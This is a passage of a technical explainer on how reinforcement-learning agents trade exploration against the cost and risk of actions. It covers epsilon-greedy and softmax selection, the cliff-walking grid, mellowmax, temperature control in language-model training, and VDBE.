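# Exploration in reinforcement learning that depends on the cost and risk of actions

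## Exploration, its costs and the fixed exploration rate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot controller or a model of a foraging animal. After each action, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation. According to *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), the most important difference from supervised learning is that nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run. To find out, the agent has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best.

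The simplest methods explore at a fixed rate, regardless of an action's cost. When a delivery robot explores this way, it is as likely to try the staircase as the corridor. Researchers have therefore proposed exploration schedules (rules that set how much an agent explores) that depend on the estimated value of an action, recent learning errors, or expected cost and risk. All of these schedules start from the fixed rate and try to correct a flaw in it.

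### Action values and the TD error

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected total future reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 often reduces the weight of later rewards.

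The agent has to estimate these values. Most of the methods below do so with the temporal-difference (TD) error, the difference between an estimate and the newer estimate that the agent can form one step later. *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives the example of a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes, she is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25. She can raise her estimate for the whole drive towards 50 minutes without waiting to get home.

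Two algorithms apply this idea to action values, and they differ in one term. Q-learning uses the update

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma \max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)\,]$$

where S' is the next state, α is a step size and the bracket is the TD error. SARSA replaces the maximum with the value of the action A' that the agent actually takes next:

$$Q(S,A) \leftarrow Q(S,A) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma\, Q(S',A') - Q(S,A)\,]$$

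SARSA is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It is an on-policy method, which means it estimates the values of the agent's actual behaviour, including its exploration. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it estimates the values of the best policy even while the agent behaves differently.

### Epsilon-greedy selection

Neither update determines which action the agent takes. The most common rule for choosing one is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value (the greedy action), and otherwise it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. Since the random pick can also be the greedy action, with m actions the greedy one has probability 1 − ε + ε/m and each of the others has ε/m. For ε = 0.1 and four actions, these probabilities are 0.925 and 0.025.

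Even exploration this crude can earn more reward than none. Sutton and Barto ran greedy and epsilon-greedy learners on 2,000 random ten-armed bandit problems, which have a single state and ten actions with noisy rewards. The purely greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of the problems, because it often abandoned that action for good after an unlucky first sample. It earned about 1 per step, compared with a best possible reward of about 1.55. A learner with epsilon 0.1 usually found the best action early but could never choose it more than 91% of the time. A learner with epsilon 0.01 improved more slowly but would eventually overtake the one with epsilon 0.1.

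That trade suggests starting with a high epsilon and lowering it over time, and many designers do this. It changes when the agent explores but not what it explores. Poole and Mackworth, in *Exploration and Exploitation*, object that epsilon-greedy treats every action except the best one alike, so an action that looks nearly as good gets no more trials than one that looks terrible. (Softmax selection, which weights actions by their estimated values, is the standard reply.)

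### What exploring can cost

"Cost" has three meanings in this literature. The first is reward forgone. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a room of gambling machines that need no deposit, so the only cost of trying a bad machine is a wasted pull. Regret is the reward that an agent can expect to lose over the whole of learning, compared with acting optimally from the start. They prefer regret to speed of learning as a measure, since an algorithm that learns the best policy quickly may incur needlessly large penalties on the way.

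The second is the cost of acting or observing, such as fuel, a laboratory fee or wear on a motor. The agent incurs it whether or not it learns anything. The third is harm. Sutton and Barto point out that the gambling problem also describes a doctor who chooses among experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients, with each patient's survival or well-being as the reward. The mathematics is identical, but a patient's death is a far more serious loss than a wasted pull.

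A designer can include an action's price in the reward signal by subtracting it from the reward, provided the two share a unit. The signal cannot include regret, the reward forgone relative to an optimal agent, because the environment never provides what an optimal agent would have received. An analyst can compute regret on a test problem with a known solution, but the learner can at best estimate it.

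A designer can represent harm as a large negative reward, as the classic examples do, but this lets the agent trade harm against other rewards. If each step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −100, an agent that maximises expected reward will accept a fall whenever doing so saves more than a hundred steps, and it will treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of falling as equal to one extra step. The penalty also doesn't prevent the first accident, because an agent without prior knowledge learns of the penalty by incurring it. A designer who wants to put a limit on harm needs a separate cost signal, as in constrained Markov decision processes, where the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on expected total cost.

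### The cliff-walking grid

The standard illustration of harm from fixed-rate exploration is a small grid in Sutton and Barto's textbook. *LEARN_CW_Script* (Weatherwax, 2007), a program that reproduces the example, uses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is the bottom-left cell, the goal is the bottom-right cell, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Each move earns −1, except that stepping into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode ends only at the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

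The shortest route takes 13 moves: one up, eleven right along the edge and one down. The cliff is one step away at eleven of these decisions. At the start cell the dangerous move is right, and in the ten cells above the cliff it is down. With epsilon 0.1, the agent randomly picks the dangerous move with probability 0.025 each time. The chance of getting past all eleven is 0.975^11, or about 0.76, so roughly 24% of episodes include a fall, ignoring random detours, which add a little exposure. Because the agent must start again after each fall, it falls about 0.32 times per episode on average. These falls lose about 32 points of reward per episode, compared with 13 for the walk itself.

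Sutton and Barto ran both algorithms on this grid with epsilon 0.1. After an initial period, Q-learning learned the values of the edge path but still fell off it occasionally. SARSA learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward per episode during learning, even though Q-learning had the better estimate of the optimal policy.

The reason is the one term in which the updates differ, the value of the next cell. Suppose the agent moves right from one edge cell to the next. Q-learning values the new cell by its best action. Stepping down from there is worth about −113 (the fall, then 13 moves from the start), but this does not affect the maximum, so a fall does not lower the value of walking along the edge. SARSA values the new cell by the action the agent takes there, which is the step off the cliff one time in forty. On average this lowers the value of each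 edge cell by about 2.5 points, or about 25 over ten cells, while walking one row higher adds only two moves. From that row, the agent needs two random downward moves in succession to fall, a chance of 1 in 1,600 at each cell. The risk of a fall drops to about 3% per episode, most of it from the start cell, which every route uses.

More training does not fix Q-learning's poor performance while epsilon stays at 0.1. Van Seijen and colleagues, whose measurements Sutton and Barto adapt, compared the algorithms over 100 and over 100,000 episodes. They attribute the results to Q-learning's early routes keeping some distance from the cliff and later updates pulling them towards the edge. The greedy policy improves, but the agent earns less reward when it follows that policy while still exploring. Expected SARSA, which averages the values of the possible next actions weighted by their probabilities,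 kept SARSA's advantage over Q-learning and outperformed SARSA over a wide range of step sizes.

A smaller example shows that the best policy itself can depend on the exploration rate. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) constructed a problem with three states and two actions. Without exploration, the better action in one of the states is worth 75.8 and the other 74.9. If half of the agent's moves are exploratory, the first action becomes the worse one, at 58.6 against 58.8, because it leads to a state where a random choice loses a lot of reward. These differences are tiny, but Singh and colleagues note that they can be larger in other problems.

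### Fitting the policy to the exploration rule

SARSA accounts for exploration as a by-product of its update. In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018) made accounting for it the objective. They fix the exploration rule beforehand, then look for the policy that earns the most reward when an exploration policy π₀ overrides its choice with probability epsilon. For epsilon-greedy, π₀ picks actions uniformly at random.

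They solve this by treating exploration as though it were part of the environment. In a surrogate decision process, choosing action a yields the reward

$$r_\varepsilon(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\, r(s,a) + \varepsilon\, r^{\pi_0}(s)$$

where the last term is the average reward under π₀, and the transition probabilities are mixed in the same proportions. Choosing "right" beside the cliff then means a lottery with a small chance of going over. The ordinary optimal policy of this surrogate process is the best policy for the real one under the given exploration rule.

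The paper offers two ways to learn it. The "expected" version changes the Q-learning target so that the next state's value is (1 − ε) times the maximum plus ε times the average under π₀. The "surrogate" version credits each outcome to the action the agent intended, even when a random action replaced it. In the paper's deep-learning experiments, the surrogate version required little more than storing a different action in the agent's memory of past steps.

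A policy that allows for exploration is in general not the best policy without it. Shani and colleagues bound the resulting loss, relative to optimal behaviour with no exploration, by

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here δ is the error in the estimated values, and L is the maximum of L(s) over all states, where L(s) is the loss from acting once according to π₀ in state s and optimally afterward. The first term grows with epsilon, while the second shrinks because errors in the estimates matter less when the agent ignores the estimates part of the time.

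L(s) is useful apart from the bound because it measures the average loss from one random action in a given state. The cliff grid lacks the discounting that the bound needs, but it still shows how much this loss can vary between states. In the middle of the edge path, six columns short of the goal, a move up or left loses 2 points, a move right loses nothing and a move down loses 106, so a random move loses 27.5 on average. One row higher, the average loss is 1. Fixed-rate exploration uses the same epsilon in both cells.

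When epsilon varies from state to state, the first term of the bound depends on the largest product ε(s)L(s), which gives a formal reason to explore less where a random action does more harm. Shani and colleagues tested this on a modified cliff grid with a narrow passage between its two halves, +1 at the goal, −1 for a fall, and a very small reward for staying near the start. Crossing the passage by chance takes a lot of exploration, so they set epsilon to 0.3. With that much exploration, the best policy is to stay on the left, collecting the small rewards, and never cross. Lowering epsilon to 0.1 in the passage and the two states around it, while keeping 0.3 elsewhere, made the agent less overcautious and improved performance. The same adjustment did not help ordinary Q-learning. However, the designers had to know in advance which states were dangerous, and an agent in a new environment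 does not have this knowledge.

They also tested five Atari games in which a wrong move can suddenly end the episode, with epsilon set to 0.01 during training. The surrogate version raised the average training score from about 8,600 to 11,500 on Riverraid and from 1,190 to 1,910 on Frostbite. The differences were small on Breakout, where the ordinary method scored slightly higher in evaluation. The expected version did worse than the ordinary method on Frostbite. They concede that allowing for exploration can hurt performance in games that demand precision.

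The paper proves that once an agent has the best policy for a given epsilon, reducing epsilon while keeping that policy never lowers its expected reward. An agent can therefore train cautiously and then stop exploring. This guarantee applies when exploration replaces actions at random, as in epsilon-greedy, but not when designers add Gaussian noise to continuous controls such as joint torques. The paper also proves that reducing Gaussian noise can worsen performance.

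### Choosing the rate

If the exploration rate has to stay fixed, it still has to be chosen. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, observe that epsilon-greedy often matches or beats more elaborate methods, but that there is little systematic guidance on which epsilon suits which environment. They worked out which epsilon suits a simple environment, where a forager lives on a line of sites. It starts at one end, where it collects a reward of 1 per step, and does not know that the far end, d steps away, gives a reward of R per step. The sites between give no reward. With probability epsilon the forager moves to a random neighbouring site, and otherwise it heads for (or stays at) the best reward it has found.

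Nothing in this world can injure the forager, so the only cost is travel time, an opportunity cost that the gambling-machine model leaves out. Even so, outside extreme cases, expected reward has two local peaks, one at an epsilon of zero and one at an intermediate rate, and R and d determine which is higher. With R = 2.5 and d = 10, the best rate is zero, so the forager should never leave home. Doubling R to 5 or halving the distance d makes the intermediate rate better.

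As R increases at a fixed distance, the best exploration rate therefore stays at zero until R reaches a critical value, jumps to a positive rate, and then rises gradually. As the distance grows at a fixed R, the best rate rises and then drops abruptly to zero. Both jumps occur because the rate is fixed, so a forager that wanders enough to find the distant reward keeps wandering away from it at the same rate after finding it.

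The calculation is exact for this model, but the model is one-dimensional and has only two rewards, which never run out. Wolfe and Plotkin also found that a rate chosen for the average distance works nearly as well when the distance varies at random, except near the boundary between staying and exploring. There, a designer who slightly misjudges the distant reward could pick a rate from the wrong regime.

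### Letting exploration fade

One remedy for the forager's difficulty after its discovery is to explore less as learning proceeds. Singh and colleagues state the standard condition under which this is safe for learning, which they call "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". First, the agent must try every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often. Second, its choices must become greedy in the limit. They proved that SARSA converges to the optimal policy under this condition, together with standard requirements on step sizes and a table that stores a separate value for each state and action. Q-learning needs only the first part of the condition for its values to converge, but the second part makes its behaviour converge as well.

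An epsilon of c/n(s) satisfies the condition, where n(s) is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Sutton and Barto give the similar example of epsilon equal to 1/t. The agent loses adaptability, because once it has nearly stopped exploring, it will be slow to notice changes in the environment. Singh and colleagues contrast this with persistent exploration, where the agent stays adaptable but never settles on optimal behaviour.

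The first part of the condition conflicts with avoiding harm, because "every action" includes the harmful ones. Suppose a state has four actions, one of them harmful, and epsilon is 1/t, where t counts visits to that state. On visit t, the random draw picks the harmful action with probability 1/(4t). Over a million visits, the expected number of harmful draws is about 3.6, far fewer than the 25,000 expected with a constant epsilon of 0.1. But more than half of the 3.6 falls within the first thousand visits, when the agent knows least, and the expected number never stops growing. After a billion visits it is about 5.3.

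A risk of 3.6 in a million may be acceptable if the harm is a scratched bumper. But the theorem no longer applies if the harm destroys the agent, because Singh and colleagues assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. A wrecked robot cannot return to the start and try again, unlike the walker on the cliff grid.

Fading exploration faster does not remove the conflict. With epsilon equal to 1/t², the expected number of random choices of the harmful action is about 0.41 over an unlimited number of visits. But the same figure holds for every other action that does not currently look best, and one of those may actually be the best. The agent may then never try it, so convergence is no longer guaranteed. A schedule that depends only on time or on visits gives all non-greedy actions the same probability, so it cannot make the agent explore the harmful action less without also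 making it explore the good one less.

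## Softmax selection, which tries an action less often the worse it looks

Softmax selection gives each action its own probability instead of treating all the non-greedy ones alike. In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The rule also goes by the names Boltzmann and Gibbs exploration, and many papers write β or η for the inverse temperature 1/τ. Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the sum and leaves the odds between them:

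$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)} = e^{(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))/\tau}$$

How often softmax selection chooses one action relative to another depends only on the difference in their values divided by the temperature. In an example from *Exploration and Exploitation*, an agent at temperature 1 chooses an action about 14% as often as one worth two points more.

### A worked example

Suppose a state has three actions with estimated values of 10, 9 and 0. The table compares softmax at two temperatures with epsilon-greedy. The last column shows how much value the agent loses per choice, on average, by not always taking the best action.

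| Rule | Q = 10 | Q = 9 | Q = 0 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.00003 | 0.27 |
| Softmax, temperature 10 | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.162 | 2.02 |
| Epsilon-greedy, epsilon 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.37 |

At temperature 1, the agent tries the promising alternative more than a quarter of the time and the bad action about once in 30,000 choices. Epsilon-greedy tries each of them once in 30 choices. Softmax therefore explores four times as often but still loses less reward. At temperature 10, this advantage is gone because the agent takes the bad action on one choice in six.

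Whether a temperature is high or low depends on the scale of the rewards, so a softmax agent's protection from a bad action depends on matching the temperature to that scale. If a designer recorded the same rewards in tenths of a point, the values would become 100, 90 and 0, and a temperature of 10 would give the probabilities in the first row. A change of units doesn't affect epsilon-greedy, which depends only on which action ranks first.

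The designer needs a temperature of at most 10/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.72, to make the bad action a million times less likely than the best one. At 0.72, the agent still picks the second action about a quarter as often as the best. The bad action is worth 10 less than the best and the second action only 1 less, so the bad action's probability relative to the best is about (1/4)^10, or roughly one in a million. If the bad action were worth 7 instead of 0, the agent would pick it about 1.6% as often as the best at the same temperature.

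The gap is very large in the cliff-walking grid. In the middle of the edge path, stepping off the cliff loses 106 points relative to the best action, while a detour loses 2. Once an agent has learned these values, softmax at temperature 1 almost never chooses the fall, so SARSA gains little by avoiding the edge. But at temperature 50, the agent steps off with probability 0.039, which is worse than the 0.025 for epsilon-greedy with epsilon 0.1.

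### Why the exponential?

Many rules would favour better-looking actions. Softmax is the one that maximises expected value plus temperature times entropy. The entropy of a policy,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a),$$

measures how spread out its choices are. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum of ln m when the agent picks uniformly among m actions. The problem is then to maximise

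$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) + \tau H(\pi)$$

over all probability distributions. Adding a multiplier μ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, and setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero, gives

$$Q(a) - \tau\ln\pi(a) - \tau - \mu = 0.$$

So π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/τ). The objective is concave, which makes this the maximum.

In the example at temperature 1, always taking the best action scores 10, a uniform choice scores 7.43, and softmax scores 10.31, of which 9.73 is expected value and 0.58 is entropy. Softmax has the highest score of any policy, and the greedy policy has no entropy, so the expected value softmax gives up is at most τ times its entropy. With m actions, that is at most τ ln m, or 1.10 points per choice for three actions at temperature 1. This limit applies to losses calculated from the current estimates, which may be wrong.

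In a problem with many states, the agent's choice also affects how much reward and entropy it can collect later. In *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018) derived the optimal policy for this case in continuous time. It again has the exponential form, and the exponent combines an action's immediate reward with the action's effect on future value.

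They solved the linear-quadratic case exactly. Here the state changes as a linear function of itself and the action, with random noise, and the reward is a quadratic function of the state and action. Engineers use such models for tasks like holding a vehicle near a set course without too much steering. The best exploratory policy is a Gaussian distribution over actions. Its mean is the action that would be optimal without exploration, and its variance is proportional to the temperature λ.

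Wang and colleagues define the cost of exploration as the best achievable discounted reward minus the discounted reward of the exploratory policy, leaving out the entropy bonus. For linear-quadratic problems it is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2\rho}$$

where ρ is the discount rate. A temperature of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.05 cost 2 points in total, whatever the dynamics and the rewards.

The simplest case shows why. In it, the reward for action u is −(N/2)u² − Qu, where N and Q are constants and N sets how steeply the reward falls away from the best action. The optimal variance is λ/N, so the average loss per unit of time is N/2 times that, or λ/2. Over an unlimited future with discount rate ρ, the total loss is λ/(2ρ). If the reward falls away twice as steeply, the optimal policy halves its variance, so the total loss stays the same.

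This is a closed-form rule for cost-dependent exploration, where "cost" means reward forgone. It assumes a smooth quadratic reward, which cannot represent a cliff. It also assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics, and uses the entropy term to represent the benefits of learning. Wang and colleagues find that the variance shrinks further when actions make the system noisier. A simple explanation is that random actions in such a system add noise that itself lowers the reward, so the policy uses fewer of them. Wang and colleagues offer a more complicated one, that volatile environments provide more opportunities to learn.

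### An untried action can look harmless

Softmax avoids actions with low estimated values, but a harmful action only gets a low estimate after the agent has tried it or something similar. Until then, its estimate is the initial value the designer chose. *Exploration and Exploitation* notes that high initial values make unexplored parts of a problem look good. Zero is a high initial value if every reward is negative.

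The cliff grid is such a problem. Suppose the agent stands on the edge, and all its estimates started at zero. It has tried three of the moves often enough to lower their estimates to −5, but it has never tried stepping down. At temperature 1, softmax steps off the cliff with probability 0.98. Epsilon-greedy is only slightly less likely to do so, with probability 0.925, because the untried move now has the highest estimate.

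One fall may not fully correct the estimate. With a step size of 0.1, a fall lowers the estimate from 0 to about −10, still far above the true value of about −113. The chance of a second fall from that cell then drops to 0.2% at temperature 1 but is still 17% at temperature 10.

The designer could start all estimates very low, but then the agent may never try some good actions. *Exploration and Exploitation* recommends initial values close to the final ones. For a dangerous action, the designer would need to know about the danger in advance. Even accurate estimates can fail to reflect risk, because a small chance of a large loss can have the same average value as a guaranteed small loss. Softmax then gives both actions the same probability, unless the designer adds a separate cost term to the exponent.

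### Temperature schedules and sample counts

Designers often lower the temperature over time, just as they lower epsilon. Kaelbling and colleagues report that softmax works well when the best action is clearly better than the rest and less well when the actions' values are close. They also report that it can converge more slowly than necessary unless designers tune the temperature schedule by hand with great care.

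In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015), the inverse temperature rises in proportion to time, β = kt, and short trial runs determine k. The paper also tries an inverse temperature that rises as recent value errors shrink, with similar results. (A hybrid called VDBE-Softmax sets epsilon from recent value changes and uses softmax only for the exploratory moves.)

*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) analyses how such schedules fail on bandit problems, where the goal is regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, meeting that goal requires the inverse temperature η to eventually grow at least as fast as ln(tΔ²)/Δ, where t is the round. Otherwise the agent chooses the worse action too often, even if it knows both averages exactly. The paper also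 shows that if η exceeds 2 ln t from the start, there are problems where regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The proof uses two gambling machines. One always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 with probability 0.5 + Δ and nothing otherwise, so it is better on average. Suppose Δ = 0.1, the schedule is η = 4 ln t, and the agent starts by pulling each machine once. There is a 40% chance that the better machine pays nothing on that first pull. The agent then estimates its value at 0 and the other machine's at 0.5, and returns to it in round t with probability 1/(1 + t²). These probabilities shrink so quickly that the agent has a 68% chance of never going back. Overall, the agent has about a 27% chance of settling permanently on the worse machine.

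The same schedule is also too random in later rounds. An agent that has learned both averages correctly still picks the worse machine 2.5% of the time at round 10,000, and its regret grows roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power 0.6.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a schedule that avoids both problems. It holds η at 1 for a long initial period and then jumps to ln(tΔ²)/Δ. For the two machines and a million rounds, the initial period in their theorem is about 120,000 rounds. The designer must know both the gap and the total number of rounds beforehand, which is rarely possible. Their theorems rule out schedules that rise too quickly from the start or too slowly in the long run. The paper's summary is broader: every monotone schedule is suboptimal, and this one works because it is non-monotone. That is inaccurate, because η never decreases in this schedule, which makes it monotone.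 The paper concludes that standard softmax is no better than epsilon-greedy for keeping regret low.

The underlying flaw is that a single temperature ignores how often the agent has sampled each action. Two actions with an estimate of 5 get the same probability, even if one estimate comes from a thousand trials and the other from one. The paper's repair uses a known equivalence. Adding independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) to each value, scaled by the temperature, and taking the largest result is the same as softmax sampling. Their method, Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, gives each action its own noise scale:

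$$I_{t+1} = \arg\max_i \left\{\hat\mu_{t,i} + \frac{C}{\sqrt{N_{t,i}}}\,Z_{t,i}\right\}$$

Here μ̂ is the average reward observed from action i, N is the number of times the agent has tried it, Z is the Gumbel noise and C is a constant. After 100 trials the noise is a tenth as wide as after one. With C equal to σ, a measure of how much rewards vary, the regret is at most of order

$$\sum_{i>1}\frac{\sigma^2\ln^2(T\Delta_i^2/\sigma^2)}{\Delta_i}$$

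where T is the number of rounds, action 1 is the best and Δᵢ is the gap between it and action i. The designer no longer needs to know the gaps or T. This is worse by one logarithmic factor than the bound for UCB, a standard method that adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate. There is also a bound that does not depend on the gaps at all, of order √(KT) ln K for K actions.

The repair is counterproductive for avoiding harm because it makes the agent more likely to sample actions it has rarely tried, including harmful ones it knows nothing about. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) proposes a simpler change, adding a small amount of pure exploration to softmax, and its regret bounds require that amount to be above zero. This again gives every action a minimum probability, however bad it looks.

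Sledge and Príncipe (2022), in *Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say that most schedules for epsilon and temperature in multi-state problems are heuristic and depend on knowledge of the particular environment. Their method instead adjusts the exploration rate automatically, based on what the agent has learned so far. They report that it found better policies in fewer episodes than epsilon-greedy or softmax on Game Boy games, where a mistake loses only points.

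### Instability in SARSA, and mellowmax

Softmax can also prevent the value estimates from settling. SARSA converges with epsilon-greedy selection in a table-based problem, but *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) gives an example with two states and two actions where SARSA with softmax does not. With an inverse temperature of 16.55 and a discount factor of 0.98, the estimates kept moving between two sets of values, each consistent with the update rule.

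Convergence proofs usually need the rule for averaging the next state's action values to be a non-expansion, meaning that the average never changes by more than the largest change in any action value. Discounting then shrinks the difference between any two sets of estimates at every update, so they converge to the same values. The softmax average breaks this condition because raising an action's value also raises its weight. At temperature 1, two actions worth 2 and 0 average 1.762. Raising the first value by 0.1 raises the average by 0.109, which is still 0.107 after applying a discount factor of 0.98.

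Asadi and Littman's replacement, mellowmax, is

$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{\omega}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\omega x_i}\right)$$

Mellowmax approaches the maximum as ω grows and the plain mean as ω approaches zero, and it is provably a non-expansion. The agent chooses actions using the highest-entropy policy whose average value equals the mellowmax value. This policy is a softmax with a temperature that the agent computes separately in each state. SARSA with this policy converges to a single set of values.

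The softmax average can make repeated value updates unstable, but this is uncommon. On 200 randomly generated decision problems, the updates failed to finish within 1,000 iterations in 8 cases, and 3 problems had more than one solution. Mellowmax had no failures. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) reports that replacing the maximum with a softmax average in the learning targets of deep Q-networks improved their test scores, even though the operator lacks the usual guarantee.

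Asadi and Littman also compared the action-selection rules on a taxi task that gives 1 point for delivering one passenger, 3 for two and 15 for three. SARSA with epsilon-greedy rarely delivered all three. Softmax and mellowmax both scored significantly higher, and mellowmax did no worse than softmax. Nothing in this task harms the taxi, but in a simulated moon landing, the lander loses 100 points if it crashes. Mellowmax had a higher average return than softmax on the landing task when each used its best setting.

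However, mellowmax can weaken the protection against very bad actions. For the values 10, 9 and 0 with ω = 1, the mellowmax value is 9.21. The policy with that average value is a softmax at temperature 3.7, which takes the bad action 3.7% of the time. If the bad action were worth −1,000, plain softmax at temperature 1 would practically never take it. The mellowmax policy would still take it about once in 3,500 choices, because its average value must be 9.21 and even an equal split between the two good actions averages 9.5. Setting ω to 10 removes the problem, so the designer again has to know the scale of the rewards.

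### Temperature in the training of language models

Softmax exploration is used most today in language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, divides the scores by the temperature and samples from their softmax. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls this the most basic form of exploration in language-model training and notes that it does not systematically encourage deep exploration.

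Unlike the action values used by the agents above, logits are not estimates of future reward. Training raises the probability of tokens that led to rewarded answers, so a low probability means that the model seldom writes a token, not necessarily that writing it would turn out badly.

Much of the recent work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. During this training, entropy tends to fall until the model gives nearly the same answers each time, a problem called entropy collapse. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues, R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy. Under this formula, performance improves as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a at zero entropy.

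Later results suggest a looser link between entropy and performance. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that the correlation between the two varies greatly by task. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods of entropy control on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of them, GTPO, reduced entropy to nearly zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Too much entropy also does damage. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes an "entropy explosion" in which randomness overwhelms the learning signal, and argues for keeping entropy within a range.

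Temperature is one way to do that, but the right setting is hard to find. In code training for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 kept entropy steadier than 1.0 but produced worse results. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) samples answers to each problem at several temperatures at once, because the ranking of temperatures can reverse during training. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, choosing the temperature that keeps entropy at around 0.3, measured after the temperature adjustment. This gets around the scale problem from the worked example, because the same temperature produces a different spread for each model and stage of training, while entropy measures the spread directly.

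Some schedules raise the temperature during training, the reverse of classical cooling. *Beyond Policy Rollouts* (2026) describes EDEN, which adds noise to the model's internal representations and raises the sampling temperature over the first few hundred training steps. Training became unstable without the gradual increase. Entropy can also be controlled through the limits that training algorithms usually place on how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that removing the limit on increases raises entropy, while removing the limit on decreases lowers it.

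In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model to set its own temperature. Before each token, a small added network takes the model's internal state as input and either keeps the current temperature or sets a new one. The network is trained on the same reward as the rest of the model. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 40.9% of problems correctly, compared with 39.6% for the best fixed temperature and 39.7% for a falling temperature schedule. The network set higher temperatures at uncertain steps of the reasoning and lower ones for arithmetic and final answers. Exploration therefore varies by state, as in Shani and colleagues' cliff experiment, but no designer has to mark the sensitive states in advance.

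These temperature rules respond to entropy, the stage of training or task reward, but none takes the cost of an action into account. Zhou and colleagues maximise expected task reward alone. *TGRL* (2026) samples each prompt at a low and a high temperature and defines the gain from exploring as the difference in reward between the two groups. This is reasonable for maths problems, where a bad token wastes some computation and perhaps spoils an answer, but less so for a model that runs commands on a computer. The commands to list and to delete a directory may differ by a single token, and a temperature rule treats the choice of that token like a choice between synonyms.

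Two recent papers on language-model agents do include costs, but for whole actions rather than for sampling tokens. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), an agent can take exploratory actions, such as querying a data file, before it commits to an answer, and its reward for success shrinks as its costs add up. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) evaluates whether each use of a tool, such as a web search or a calculator, is necessary, beneficial and worth its cost. It finds that models overuse even tools that are relevant to the task. In both papers, the costs are those of gathering information, which an agent can weigh before it acts because it already knows them.

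## Exploration rates set by the size of learning errors

*Adaptive ε-Greedy Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Based on Value Differences* (2010) proposed value-difference based exploration (VDBE), which gives each state its own epsilon. A state's epsilon rises when an update changes an action value a lot and falls when the change is small. Michel Tokic, who proposed the method, treats large changes as a sign that the agent still has something to learn in that state. By contrast, a schedule based on time or visits lowers epsilon whether or not the agent's value estimates have settled. The agent computes the value changes anyway, so VDBE needs to store only one extra number per state.

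### From a value change to an exploration rate

When the agent takes action a in state s, it first updates Q(s,a) in the usual way. The change, ΔQ, is the step size times the TD error. The agent then converts the size of this change into a number between 0 and 1:

$$f = \frac{1 - e^{-|\Delta Q|/\sigma}}{1 + e^{-|\Delta Q|/\sigma}}$$

Here σ is a positive constant that Tokic calls the inverse sensitivity. The formula comes from softmax selection. The function f is the difference between the probabilities that softmax at temperature σ would give to two actions, one with the old value and one with the new. It is 0 if the value has not changed and approaches 1 as the change becomes large relative to σ.

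Finally, the agent moves the state's epsilon part of the way towards f:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}(s) = \delta f + (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t(s)$$

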